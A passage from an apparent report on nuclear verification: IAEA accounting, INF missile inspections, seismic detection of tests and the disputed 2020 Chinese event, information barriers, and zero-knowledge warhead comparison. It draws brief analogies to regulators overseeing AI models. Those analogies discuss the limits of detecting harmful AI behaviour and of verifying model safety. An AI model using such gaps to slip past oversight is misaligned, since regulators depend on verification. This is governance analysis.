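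The inspectors' return would not restore the old record. They would have to compare the June 2025 figure with whatever uranium they could find. Some of it may be under collapsed buildings, where nobody can weigh it, and some containers may have burst. Less than a tenth of the stock would be a significant quantity. Even if Iran had diverted nothing, inspectors could therefore find a shortfall large enough for a bomb and have no measurement to show whether the missing uranium was in the rubble or in a hidden store.

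## Missile treaties and test bans: inspection between equals and detection at a distance

The IAEA checks states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union made no such promise, and when they agreed to limit their missiles, they inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that treaties between two parties use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Each superpower knew how to build what it was looking for, so these treaties come closer than any IAEA case to inspection between technical equals. They can help show how much of an inspector's work requires that equality.

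### Lists, satellites and visits

The first limits, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other remote methods a state uses on its own to check another state. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers and limited warheads only indirectly, because a warhead in storage could not take part in a surprise attack. This suited satellite monitoring, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the inside of a bunker.

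Satellites are useful only if the other side leaves things in view. Several treaties therefore forbade each side to interfere with the other's technical means of verification, such as satellites, or to hide things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked |
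|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | New launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means |
| INF (1988–2019) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which both sides had to destroy | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections and a permanent watch at one factory in each country |
| START I (1994–2009) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers for each side | The INF methods, under a 74-page inspection protocol |
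| New START (2011–2026) | 1,550 deployed warheads for each side | National technical means, data exchange, notifications and a simpler set of inspections |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first of these treaties to use inspectors. Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and then kept the list up to date. Inspectors checked a selection of the entries. A missile stayed on the list until the other side had verified its destruction. Within three years, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States had destroyed 846.

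FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reproduces a chapter of the American inspection agency's official history that describes the short-notice visits. Once inspectors had named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there. A team of up to ten people then had 24 hours to look around, and both team chiefs signed the report before anyone left. Each side could make 20 visits a year, and each made all 60 it was allowed in the first three years.

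Most of the work was counting and measuring. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which settled practical questions under START I, agreed a kit list for inspectors that includes a measuring tape, two torches, two thermometers and three programmable calculators. Radiation detectors were the most sophisticated items. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, before using its equipment each side had to give the other a sample to examine. This addressed the suspicion that inspectors might bring in spying devices.

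### The watch at the factory gate

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, posed a special problem because it had assembled the SS-20, a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the two had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 m long on the SS-20 and 3.07 m on the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a 20 cm difference inside a sealed canister on a railway wagon.

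From July 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night. This monitoring was permitted for up to 13 years. The inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They measured every wagon large enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The United States assembled no missile that could be confused with a banned one, but offered the Magna plant to make the arrangement reciprocal.

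The Americans also had the right to X-ray the wagons with a machine called CargoScan, but the machine was delayed. According to The Moscow Times (2015), Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify the treaty. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a wagon, and the Soviet side refused because it had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. The wagon sat under American guard for eight days. The Soviet side then took it away and sent out two more without a scan.

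The treaty allowed the inspectors to use fallback methods, so they photographed the first wagon, had its canister opened and measured the other two by hand. The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and the machine was working by the end of the month, according to FAS. North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors three years later began as a similar quarrel over access, but at Votkinsk both governments wanted to keep the treaty.

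### One warhead or three

Monitoring the factory could not show which missiles were at the bases. The Soviet Union planned to move SS-25s into former SS-20 bases, and the Americans feared that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might hold an SS-20. American negotiators argued that the only feature distinguishing the missiles in the field was the number of warheads, one on the SS-25 and three on the SS-20. Nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so a detector outside should give different readings for the two missiles.

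In the summer of 1989 an American team took a detector to two Soviet bases, one for each type of missile, and recorded the neutrons coming from the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the figures, which became the benchmarks. At later inspections, both sides recorded the readings and compared them with the benchmark. The missile passed if they differed by no more than 50 per cent; otherwise, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

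Suppose the benchmark for an SS-25, which carries one warhead, is 100 neutrons in the agreed counting time. The rule then accepts anything from 50 to 150. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, here 10, so a count from an SS-25 would almost never fall outside the limits. If three warheads emitted three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20, which carries three, would give about 300, twice the upper limit. Real warheads differ in type and position, which is a good reason to measure the benchmark on actual missiles instead of calculating it.

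Inspectors could have exposed an SS-20 carrying only one warhead by opening the canister, but not by counting neutrons. The neutron count also revealed a little about the warhead itself, and researchers later developed devices designed to hide this information from the inspector.

### Where parity mattered

The inspectors did not have to be missile designers. Harahan writes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that the American officers had been military attachés, regional specialists or weapons specialists, and that the non-commissioned officers served as translators. At Votkinsk everyone took turns watching the gate, including the site's nurse, Phyllis Sanders, who had come from a trauma centre in California and worked 12-hour shifts at the monitoring equipment several times a week. After the Soviet Union broke up, states without nuclear weapons also took part in inspections.

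Weapons knowledge mattered earlier, when the two sides wrote the rules, because someone had to know which dimensions differed and whether enough neutrons would pass through the canister to be useful. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the detector. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear really were. As in Libya, specialists had turned their knowledge into a check that others could carry out. The specialists also needed Soviet cooperation, because the benchmark came from Soviet missiles.

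Equal leverage also helped. Each government accepted foreign inspectors at its factory gates because its own inspectors were at the other's, and either could retaliate if the other obstructed an inspection. An AI guardian inspecting a company could not retaliate in this way, so it would need legal powers instead. It would also lack an instrument like the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nothing comparable yet exists for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems before it happens.

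### A banned missile and an expired treaty

The INF inspections ended in 2001, when their 13-year term expired. From at least 2013, according to NTI, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty. The United States no longer had inspectors in Russia and had to rely on national technical means. In February 2017 an American official said Russia had deployed the ground-launched cruise missile in question. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that nobody had formally notified Russia of a problem, The Moscow Times (2017) reported. Russia also complained about American weapons.

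The dispute was about how far the missile could fly, which nobody can measure by inspecting a parked launcher. Evidence of range comes from observing test flights, and a government that publishes this evidence may reveal how it was collected. Baker counts the development of a banned missile among the violations that verification detected. The treaty still collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the two governments' failure to make full use of the treaty's private commission, and warn that positions tend to harden once accusations become public.

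New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its on-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August, Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce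 nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

Both countries still have their satellites, but no bilateral treaty now requires either to leave its missiles in view. This is part of a longer decline in verified arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

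### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A ban on nuclear tests is easier to check from outside, because a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate the depth, since many earthquakes begin far deeper than people could dig. They work out the location from the arrival times at several stations.

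A small event may be lost in the background noise of wind, traffic and other earthquakes. A station's software compares ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one and flags a sudden rise. Arrays of sensors do better than single instruments because the signal is similar at each sensor, while much of the noise differs. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives the ideal gain as the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors could ideally detect a signal a quarter as strong as one sensor can.

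This requires good seismology but no knowledge of bomb design. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake.

### Three inspections or seven

American and Soviet negotiators proposed sending inspectors to deal with the doubtful cases. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not numbers from seismologists, and that every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

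An invented example shows why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismographs record 50 doubtful events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. Three visits have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If ten of the events are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to about 50 and 81 per cent. Seven visits are better than three, but how many are enough depends on how many tests a cheater would need and how much a government fears missing one. Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious places first.

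The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. National technical means were enough to verify compliance.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of verification to explain why such arguments persist. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed a cheater would do this well and said any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but measurements could not determine how much risk was tolerable. Daley expects the same fight over any limit on the computation used to train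 AI.

### Two decades of joint measurement

Technical work could at least narrow the disagreements. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its magnitude, and a common formula for hard rock is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, thousands of tonnes of TNT. The constants vary with the geology. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty then stalled in the American Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. American analysts had calibrated their estimates on tests in Nevada, where the rock below absorbs more of the signal than it does under the main Soviet test site. Soviet explosions therefore looked larger than they were. In the formula, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by about 2.5, enough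 to make a legal test of 100 kilotons look like an illegal one of 250. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave them a shared calibration.

A wider effort, the Group of Scientific Experts, began in Geneva in 1976 on Sweden's initiative. It brought together seismologists from nuclear-armed and other states while governments were still far from agreeing on a complete ban. They worked out how national stations could pool their data, then tested the method. In the first full trial, in 1984, they exchanged mainly measurements taken from seismic recordings. In 1991 they exchanged more of the recordings, and from 1995 stations sent data continuously to a prototype international centre. Daley credits the group with developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. He also notes that this took two decades, which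 is too slow for AI.

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, now has 307 certified facilities in operation out of a planned 337. Some measure seismic waves, and others detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. The planned facilities are spread over 89 countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons, and all member states can access the data. A country that has never built a bomb can therefore host the instrument that detects a nuclear power's test, and its scientists can analyse the recording.

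The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) gives a magnitude of 4.08 for the first, in October 2006, which 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded. The number of stations recording a test rose to 61 for the second, in 2009, and 94 for the third, in 2013, as the explosions grew and more stations came into service. Outside estimates put the yield at less than a kiloton for the first test and between about 100 and 250 kilotons for the sixth, in 2017.

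Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. To establish that, the network's stations monitor the air for radioactive gas. A station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, and one at Takasaki in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test. No station detected any after the 2009 test. Canada and Japan can run these stations without having nuclear weapons of their own.

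### A very small event in China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had tried to conceal its testing by muffling the explosions. A second official, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75, and said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. A CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, some 700 km from China's main test site at Lop Nur, recorded the seismic signal.

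Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, replied on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. He put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima explosion. On 17 February, after Yeaw had given further details, Floyd said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He added that both were far below the threshold and that the data alone could not show what had caused them.

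The two statements are compatible. Above the detection threshold of 500 tonnes, enough stations should record an explosion anywhere in the world for analysts to locate and identify it. Below that, one or two stations may still record something, but too faintly for anyone to be sure what it was. By the formula for hard rock, a 500-tonne explosion has a magnitude of about 4.2, while a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes. If the 2020 event was a test of hundreds of tonnes, China must have muffled most of the signal. The American National Academies judged in 2012 that muffling would be technically difficult for a cheater because of uncertainty about how well it would work.

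Floyd's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 km apart, which is hard to reconcile with Yeaw's "singular explosion" unless the positions are very inaccurate. They may be, since NORSAR, a seismological foundation in Norway, found one small signal from the region and could not locate it precisely. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

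China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes the ambassador as saying that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The network cannot identify explosions of this size, so the statement does not rule one out. The organisation had encouraged this misunderstanding in October 2025, when Floyd said in an earlier *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

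Analysts can lower the detection threshold by comparing new recordings with old ones from the same place. Liang cites an estimate that this could reveal explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. Kitov applied the method to three days of data from a wide area around Lop Nur and found 30 small events where the official bulletin had one. Most of these occurred during working hours, which suggests mining, but human analysts have not yet reviewed them. A more sensitive search therefore also finds more innocent events that have to be explained.

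The threshold's importance depends on what a state could learn from a smaller test. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and some low-yield weapons, and those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help to improve designs. The network could therefore miss some tests that would be worth conducting for a state.

An on-site inspection could look for radioactive traces and might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments have been discussing the matter in confidential talks. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection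 of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that the United States accuses China of conducting.

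## Verifying warheads without learning how they are built

When IAEA inspectors in Iraq, South Africa and Libya needed to understand a bomb, the agency borrowed experts who knew how bombs are built. Inspectors checking that a state has dismantled a warhead cannot rely on such experts, because they have to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear weapon, or part of one, without learning how it is made. This is the closest nuclear inspection comes to a guardian that is less capable than the party it checks.

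### Why the inspector must stay ignorant

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans both giving and receiving help with a bomb, so a country that let a Norwegian inspector study one of its warheads could put both itself and Norway in breach. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) reports a widely held view that the treaty forbids a state from disclosing even the amount or isotopic composition of the material in a warhead. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for this problem for six years, argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the ban logically covers disclosure to the agency too.

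Warhead owners have their own reasons for secrecy. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that details such as a warhead's explosive yield relative to its mass could help another country build a weapon sooner. An owner might also lose confidence in its deterrent if an adversary could model the warhead precisely.

This is partly why the American–Soviet treaties counted missiles and bombers instead of warheads. The neutron test under the INF Treaty was acceptable because it only had to distinguish one warhead from three. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon.

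### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem together from 1996 to 2002. After the Cold War, both countries had plutonium and highly enriched uranium that they no longer needed for weapons. They wanted to put it under permanent IAEA monitoring so that they could not take it back for bombs. Much of it was still in the form of weapon parts. Shea (2001) warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the IAEA could wait decades if the owners first had to convert it into forms that revealed no secrets.

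The parties decided that inspectors would accept material in secret forms without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. This let them confirm that a quantity of weapons-grade plutonium had left military use, but not that anyone had destroyed a bomb. Under the most ambitious plans, inspectors would have identified each item as a warhead or a component of a particular model, or followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles.

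Even this required a new kind of measurement. The working group went through every method it could find, beginning with the IAEA's own, and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. It therefore proposed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, the device had to answer these questions:

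1. Is there plutonium in the container?
2. Is it weapons-grade?
3. Is there more of it than a minimum set for that storage site?

Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a spectrometer inside the device could recognise it and compare its isotopes. The plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. To find the mass, the device also counted neutrons that arrived almost together, because a single fission releases several at once. It compared each result with the agreed limit and lit a green or a red lamp. A security system shut the device down if anyone opened it.

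The negotiators also had to decide how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's usual 8 kg made little sense for countries with thousands of warheads, so the negotiators worked with about 1 per cent of the monitored stock. In a separate agreement, each country had promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. One per cent of that is 340 kg, more than 40 times the IAEA's usual figure. In a store of 1,000 equal containers, a cheat would have to falsify ten to remove 1 per cent. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check only 206 containers at random to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten.

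By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model text. Then the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest, and in 2002 the parties declared the study complete. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job.

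That was too optimistic, because the parties had not settled how the IAEA would satisfy itself that the equipment's readings could be trusted. They also disagreed about when material counted as irreversibly removed from weapons use. Mayhew thinks they could probably have resolved these questions with more time. American and Russian laboratories kept developing the device and by 2010 had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but the IAEA never carried out its own checks.

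### Who can trust the box?

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, distinguish certification from authentication. In certification, the host checks that the inspection device leaks no secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that the device works as designed and that its readings are genuine. The two conflict because the more freely one side can handle the device, the less the other can trust it.

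The Trilateral plan had the host country manufacture and certify each measuring device. This protects the host's secrets, but the inspector then has to trust a green light on a box the host built. The IAEA was to receive plutonium samples known in advance to pass or fail each test. Testing these samples would expose a broken device, but perhaps not one rigged to work properly only during such checks. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

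If the IAEA supplied the device instead, the host would examine it using undisclosed methods. Mayhew notes that the host might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. Even if the host approved it, the IAEA would have to check that nobody had altered it in the meantime. The working group's answer was for all three parties to design, make and test the equipment together.

Modern electronics make the problem worse. A chip can contain millions of components too small for an X-ray image to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden circuit. One proposal is to use computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt's team built an information barrier with no digital electronics at all. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and an inspector can X-ray or take apart each one. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The team acknowledges that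 someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and that it has not worked out how to authenticate the rest of the equipment, including the neutron source and the detector.

Random selection also helps. The inspector can supply several copies of an instrument and let the host destroy all but two, chosen at random, to look for hidden features. If the inspector has rigged two out of ten, the chance that both survive is 1 in 45. But if stealing the secret takes only one rigged copy, that copy has a 1 in 5 chance of surviving. The inspector also needs to know that the host has not swapped the surviving instruments for fakes. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes detectors that each have a unique optical pattern, which the inspector records with a laser before handing them over.

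### Britain and Norway rehearse a dismantlement

In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament. No such pair had worked together on this before. Britain and Norway invented two countries for the study. Torland wanted to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, would inspect the dismantling of one.

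| Exercise | Torland (host) | Luvania (inspector) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, Norway, 2008 | Norway | Britain | Broad agreement on what inspectors could do |
| Dismantlement, Norway, 2009 | Norway | Britain | High confidence that inspectors had followed the declared object throughout |
| First visit under strict security, Britain, 2010 | Britain | Norway | Inspectors left without a full picture of the site or its work |

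In the first two exercises the countries swapped their real roles, partly to avoid the risk of Norway learning about actual weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how the inspectors followed the object through each stage. They swept rooms and empty containers for radiation and sealed everything that might hide a way out. They mixed glitter into the adhesive on the seals and photographed the random pattern, which the host could not easily reproduce. They checked the container four times with an information barrier that the two countries had designed together, and it showed green each time.

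Some difficulties were mundane. Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have made measurements unsupervised. A more basic problem, which the two governments call the initialisation problem, was that none of the checks could show that the object had started as an Odin bomb. They concluded that a state without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantlement, but that its role in establishing that the object was a warhead was unclear.

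The 2010 exercise took place at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British nuclear weapons laboratory. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The UK-Norway Initiative's account, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012), says the hosts allowed two visits of at most 75 minutes, each by four inspectors. That limit included the time it took to change into protective clothing, which the Norwegians had not expected. The hosts refused to provide plans of the building or describe how the container was made, and they supplied and operated all the equipment.

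The Norwegians did get to choose the seals. They picked two sets at random from a batch the British provided, one to take away and destroy in testing and one for the container. But both sides lost sight of the second set before anyone applied it. The inspectors also did not know how the container was built, so they could not judge how well the seals or a radiation detector would work, or identify the routes someone might have used to remove material.

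Because the countries swapped roles, the inspectors in the successful dismantlement came from a country that builds nuclear weapons. When inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons took over, they left unsure of what they had seen. But the hosts had also become much less helpful, so the exercises cannot show how much of the difference was due to the inspectors' knowledge. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) emphasizes cooperation and recommends that the parties agree on detailed procedures before any visit, because a host may become less helpful later.

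The information barrier improved after the exercises. In 2012 the team tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of hundreds of grams of real plutonium. It could then confirm in a laboratory that the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold, but the Norwegian and British governments still describe it as a research tool. The two countries continued the work with the United States and Sweden. DSA, the Norwegian radiation protection authority, reports a later exercise in New Mexico in which the four countries also tried continuous monitoring of nuclear facilities.

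### Comparing two objects without looking at either

Glaser and colleagues point out another weakness of a device that checks for agreed properties. The host knows the thresholds, so it knows exactly how little will pass. If the minimum is 2 kg of plutonium, a container that should hold 3 kg will still pass with 2.1 kg. The alternative is to compare each item with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. This test is stricter, but it requires a detailed measurement, which is what the host most wants to keep secret.

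*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to verify warheads without learning how they are built. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea for mathematical statements, and the three physicists and computer scientists adapted it to objects. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes the game that inspired the protocol.

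Alice has two cups and says they hold the same number of marbles. Bob wants to check, but Alice does not want him to learn the number. Suppose there are 30 in each cup. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob then chooses at random which bucket goes with which cup, and they pour each cup into its bucket. He counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If the cups had held 45 marbles each, Alice would have put 55 in each bucket, and Bob would still have counted 100 in each. He learns that the cups match, but not how many marbles they held.

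Now suppose Alice is lying, and the cups hold 30 and 20. She can put 70 in one bucket and 80 in the other and hope that Bob pairs them her way. If he does, both totals are 100. If he pairs them the other way, they are 110 and 90. Alice has to fill the buckets before Bob chooses, so she escapes with a probability of 1/2. They can play again with freshly filled buckets, and her chance of surviving ten rounds is

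(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about one in a thousand.

In the warhead version, the cups represent the reference warhead and the item under inspection, and the marbles represent neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into an array of detectors behind it. More neutrons get through where the object is thin or made of lighter material, so the array would normally record a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the counts needed to bring it up to an agreed total.

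Suppose the total is 1,000. Behind a thick part of the warhead, where 300 neutrons will register, the host preloads 700 counts. Behind a thin part, where 600 will register, it preloads 400. If the item is genuine, every detector ends up near 1,000 and the picture is blank except for random variation of about 32 counts. If someone has replaced the thick part with something that lets 450 neutrons through, the detector behind it will show 1,150. That is 150 too many, almost five times the usual variation. The inspector assigns the preloaded arrays to the objects at random, so a host that prepares a special array for a fake cannot be sure that array will be used with it.

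The detectors need no electronics. They contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, and the inspector counts the bubbles. The detectors never record the secret picture, which removes the risk from hidden circuits. But if a host tries to cheat and fails, the uneven totals may reveal something about the objects, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

### What the experiments have tested

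The 2014 results came from computer calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then tested the method on a pattern of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes hidden under an aluminium hood. They used seven bubble detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the totals varied randomly around that number, as they should.

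The team also tried four fakes. The method clearly exposed a pattern with left and right reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The result was less certain when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. A genuine pattern would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 tries, so the parties would have to decide beforehand whether to treat such a result as proof of cheating or measure again.

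The odds are also less simple with real measurements than in the marble game, because a test can miss a mismatch. Suppose a host presents ten items, of which only the reference is genuine, and prepares nine arrays to suit the fakes. The inspector has a one in ten chance of assigning the one honest array to the reference. In the other nine cases there is a mismatch, and if the test misses a tenth of mismatches, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second independent round reduces this to below 4 per cent. Philippe and colleagues think that even the risk of being caught in one round may be enough to deter a host.

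A fake warhead might contain the wrong isotope of uranium in the right shape, and tests on cubes of ordinary metal can't show whether the method would detect the difference. Kowitt and colleagues tested this with their 500-part device. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the device can select an energy by counting only the neutrons that arrive during a specific interval of a few millionths of a second. It compares that count with one from an interval in which neither isotope absorbs strongly. To hide the absolute amounts, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

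The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The result is clear, but the case was easy because the two materials are at opposite ends of the enrichment scale. The team used only data from the two days when its neutron source was stable. It has not yet tested plutonium, fakes that have the right material in the wrong shape, or anything as complicated as a weapon component. Like the tests on cubes, the tests on flat uranium plates don't show whether the method would be accurate enough with a real warhead or protect its secrets well enough.

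Governments now do most of this work in research partnerships. Mayhew and colleagues expect a United Nations group of experts on verifying disarmament to begin work in 2027.

### A trusted warhead to compare with

Zero-knowledge comparison does not solve the initialisation problem. A panel at Sandia reviewed the proposal in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that the test can only show that all the objects match, so ten identical empty containers would pass. The panel did praise letting the inspector choose the detectors and objects at the last minute, because this gives the inspector a real part in a measurement that the host controls.

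The inspector therefore has to find a genuine warhead by other means. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes an unannounced visit to a missile base, where inspectors and hosts together take a weapon at random from those deployed. They keep it under joint guard and seal until they can use it, or its plutonium core, as the reference. The inspector does not need to understand the weapon. She assumes that a country would not fill its missiles with fakes, since that would give up part of its own deterrent. That assumption is a good reason to trust a deployed warhead, but it does not help with a type that is now kept only in storage.

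An inspector who knows nothing about weapon design can test whether a warhead matches a trusted reference. The question must also be precise enough for both sides to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, and it must have a physical answer that instruments can measure. Fujimoto and Benz find that AI lacks this kind of measurable answer.

Part of the method could carry over to AI. A regulator could compare a model in use with a copy it had already examined, and proposed privacy-preserving checks of AI chips aim to answer similarly narrow questions without exposing a developer's secrets. Machine-checked proofs need no reference object, because the statement to be proved is exact. But a match between two AI models shows only that they are the same model. If the regulator failed to notice that the first one was dangerous, it would approve every copy. Inspectors who could not recognise a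 genuine warhead can still get one from a missile base, but regulators have no comparable source of AI models already known to be safe.

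## Biological weapons: inspection without a scarce material

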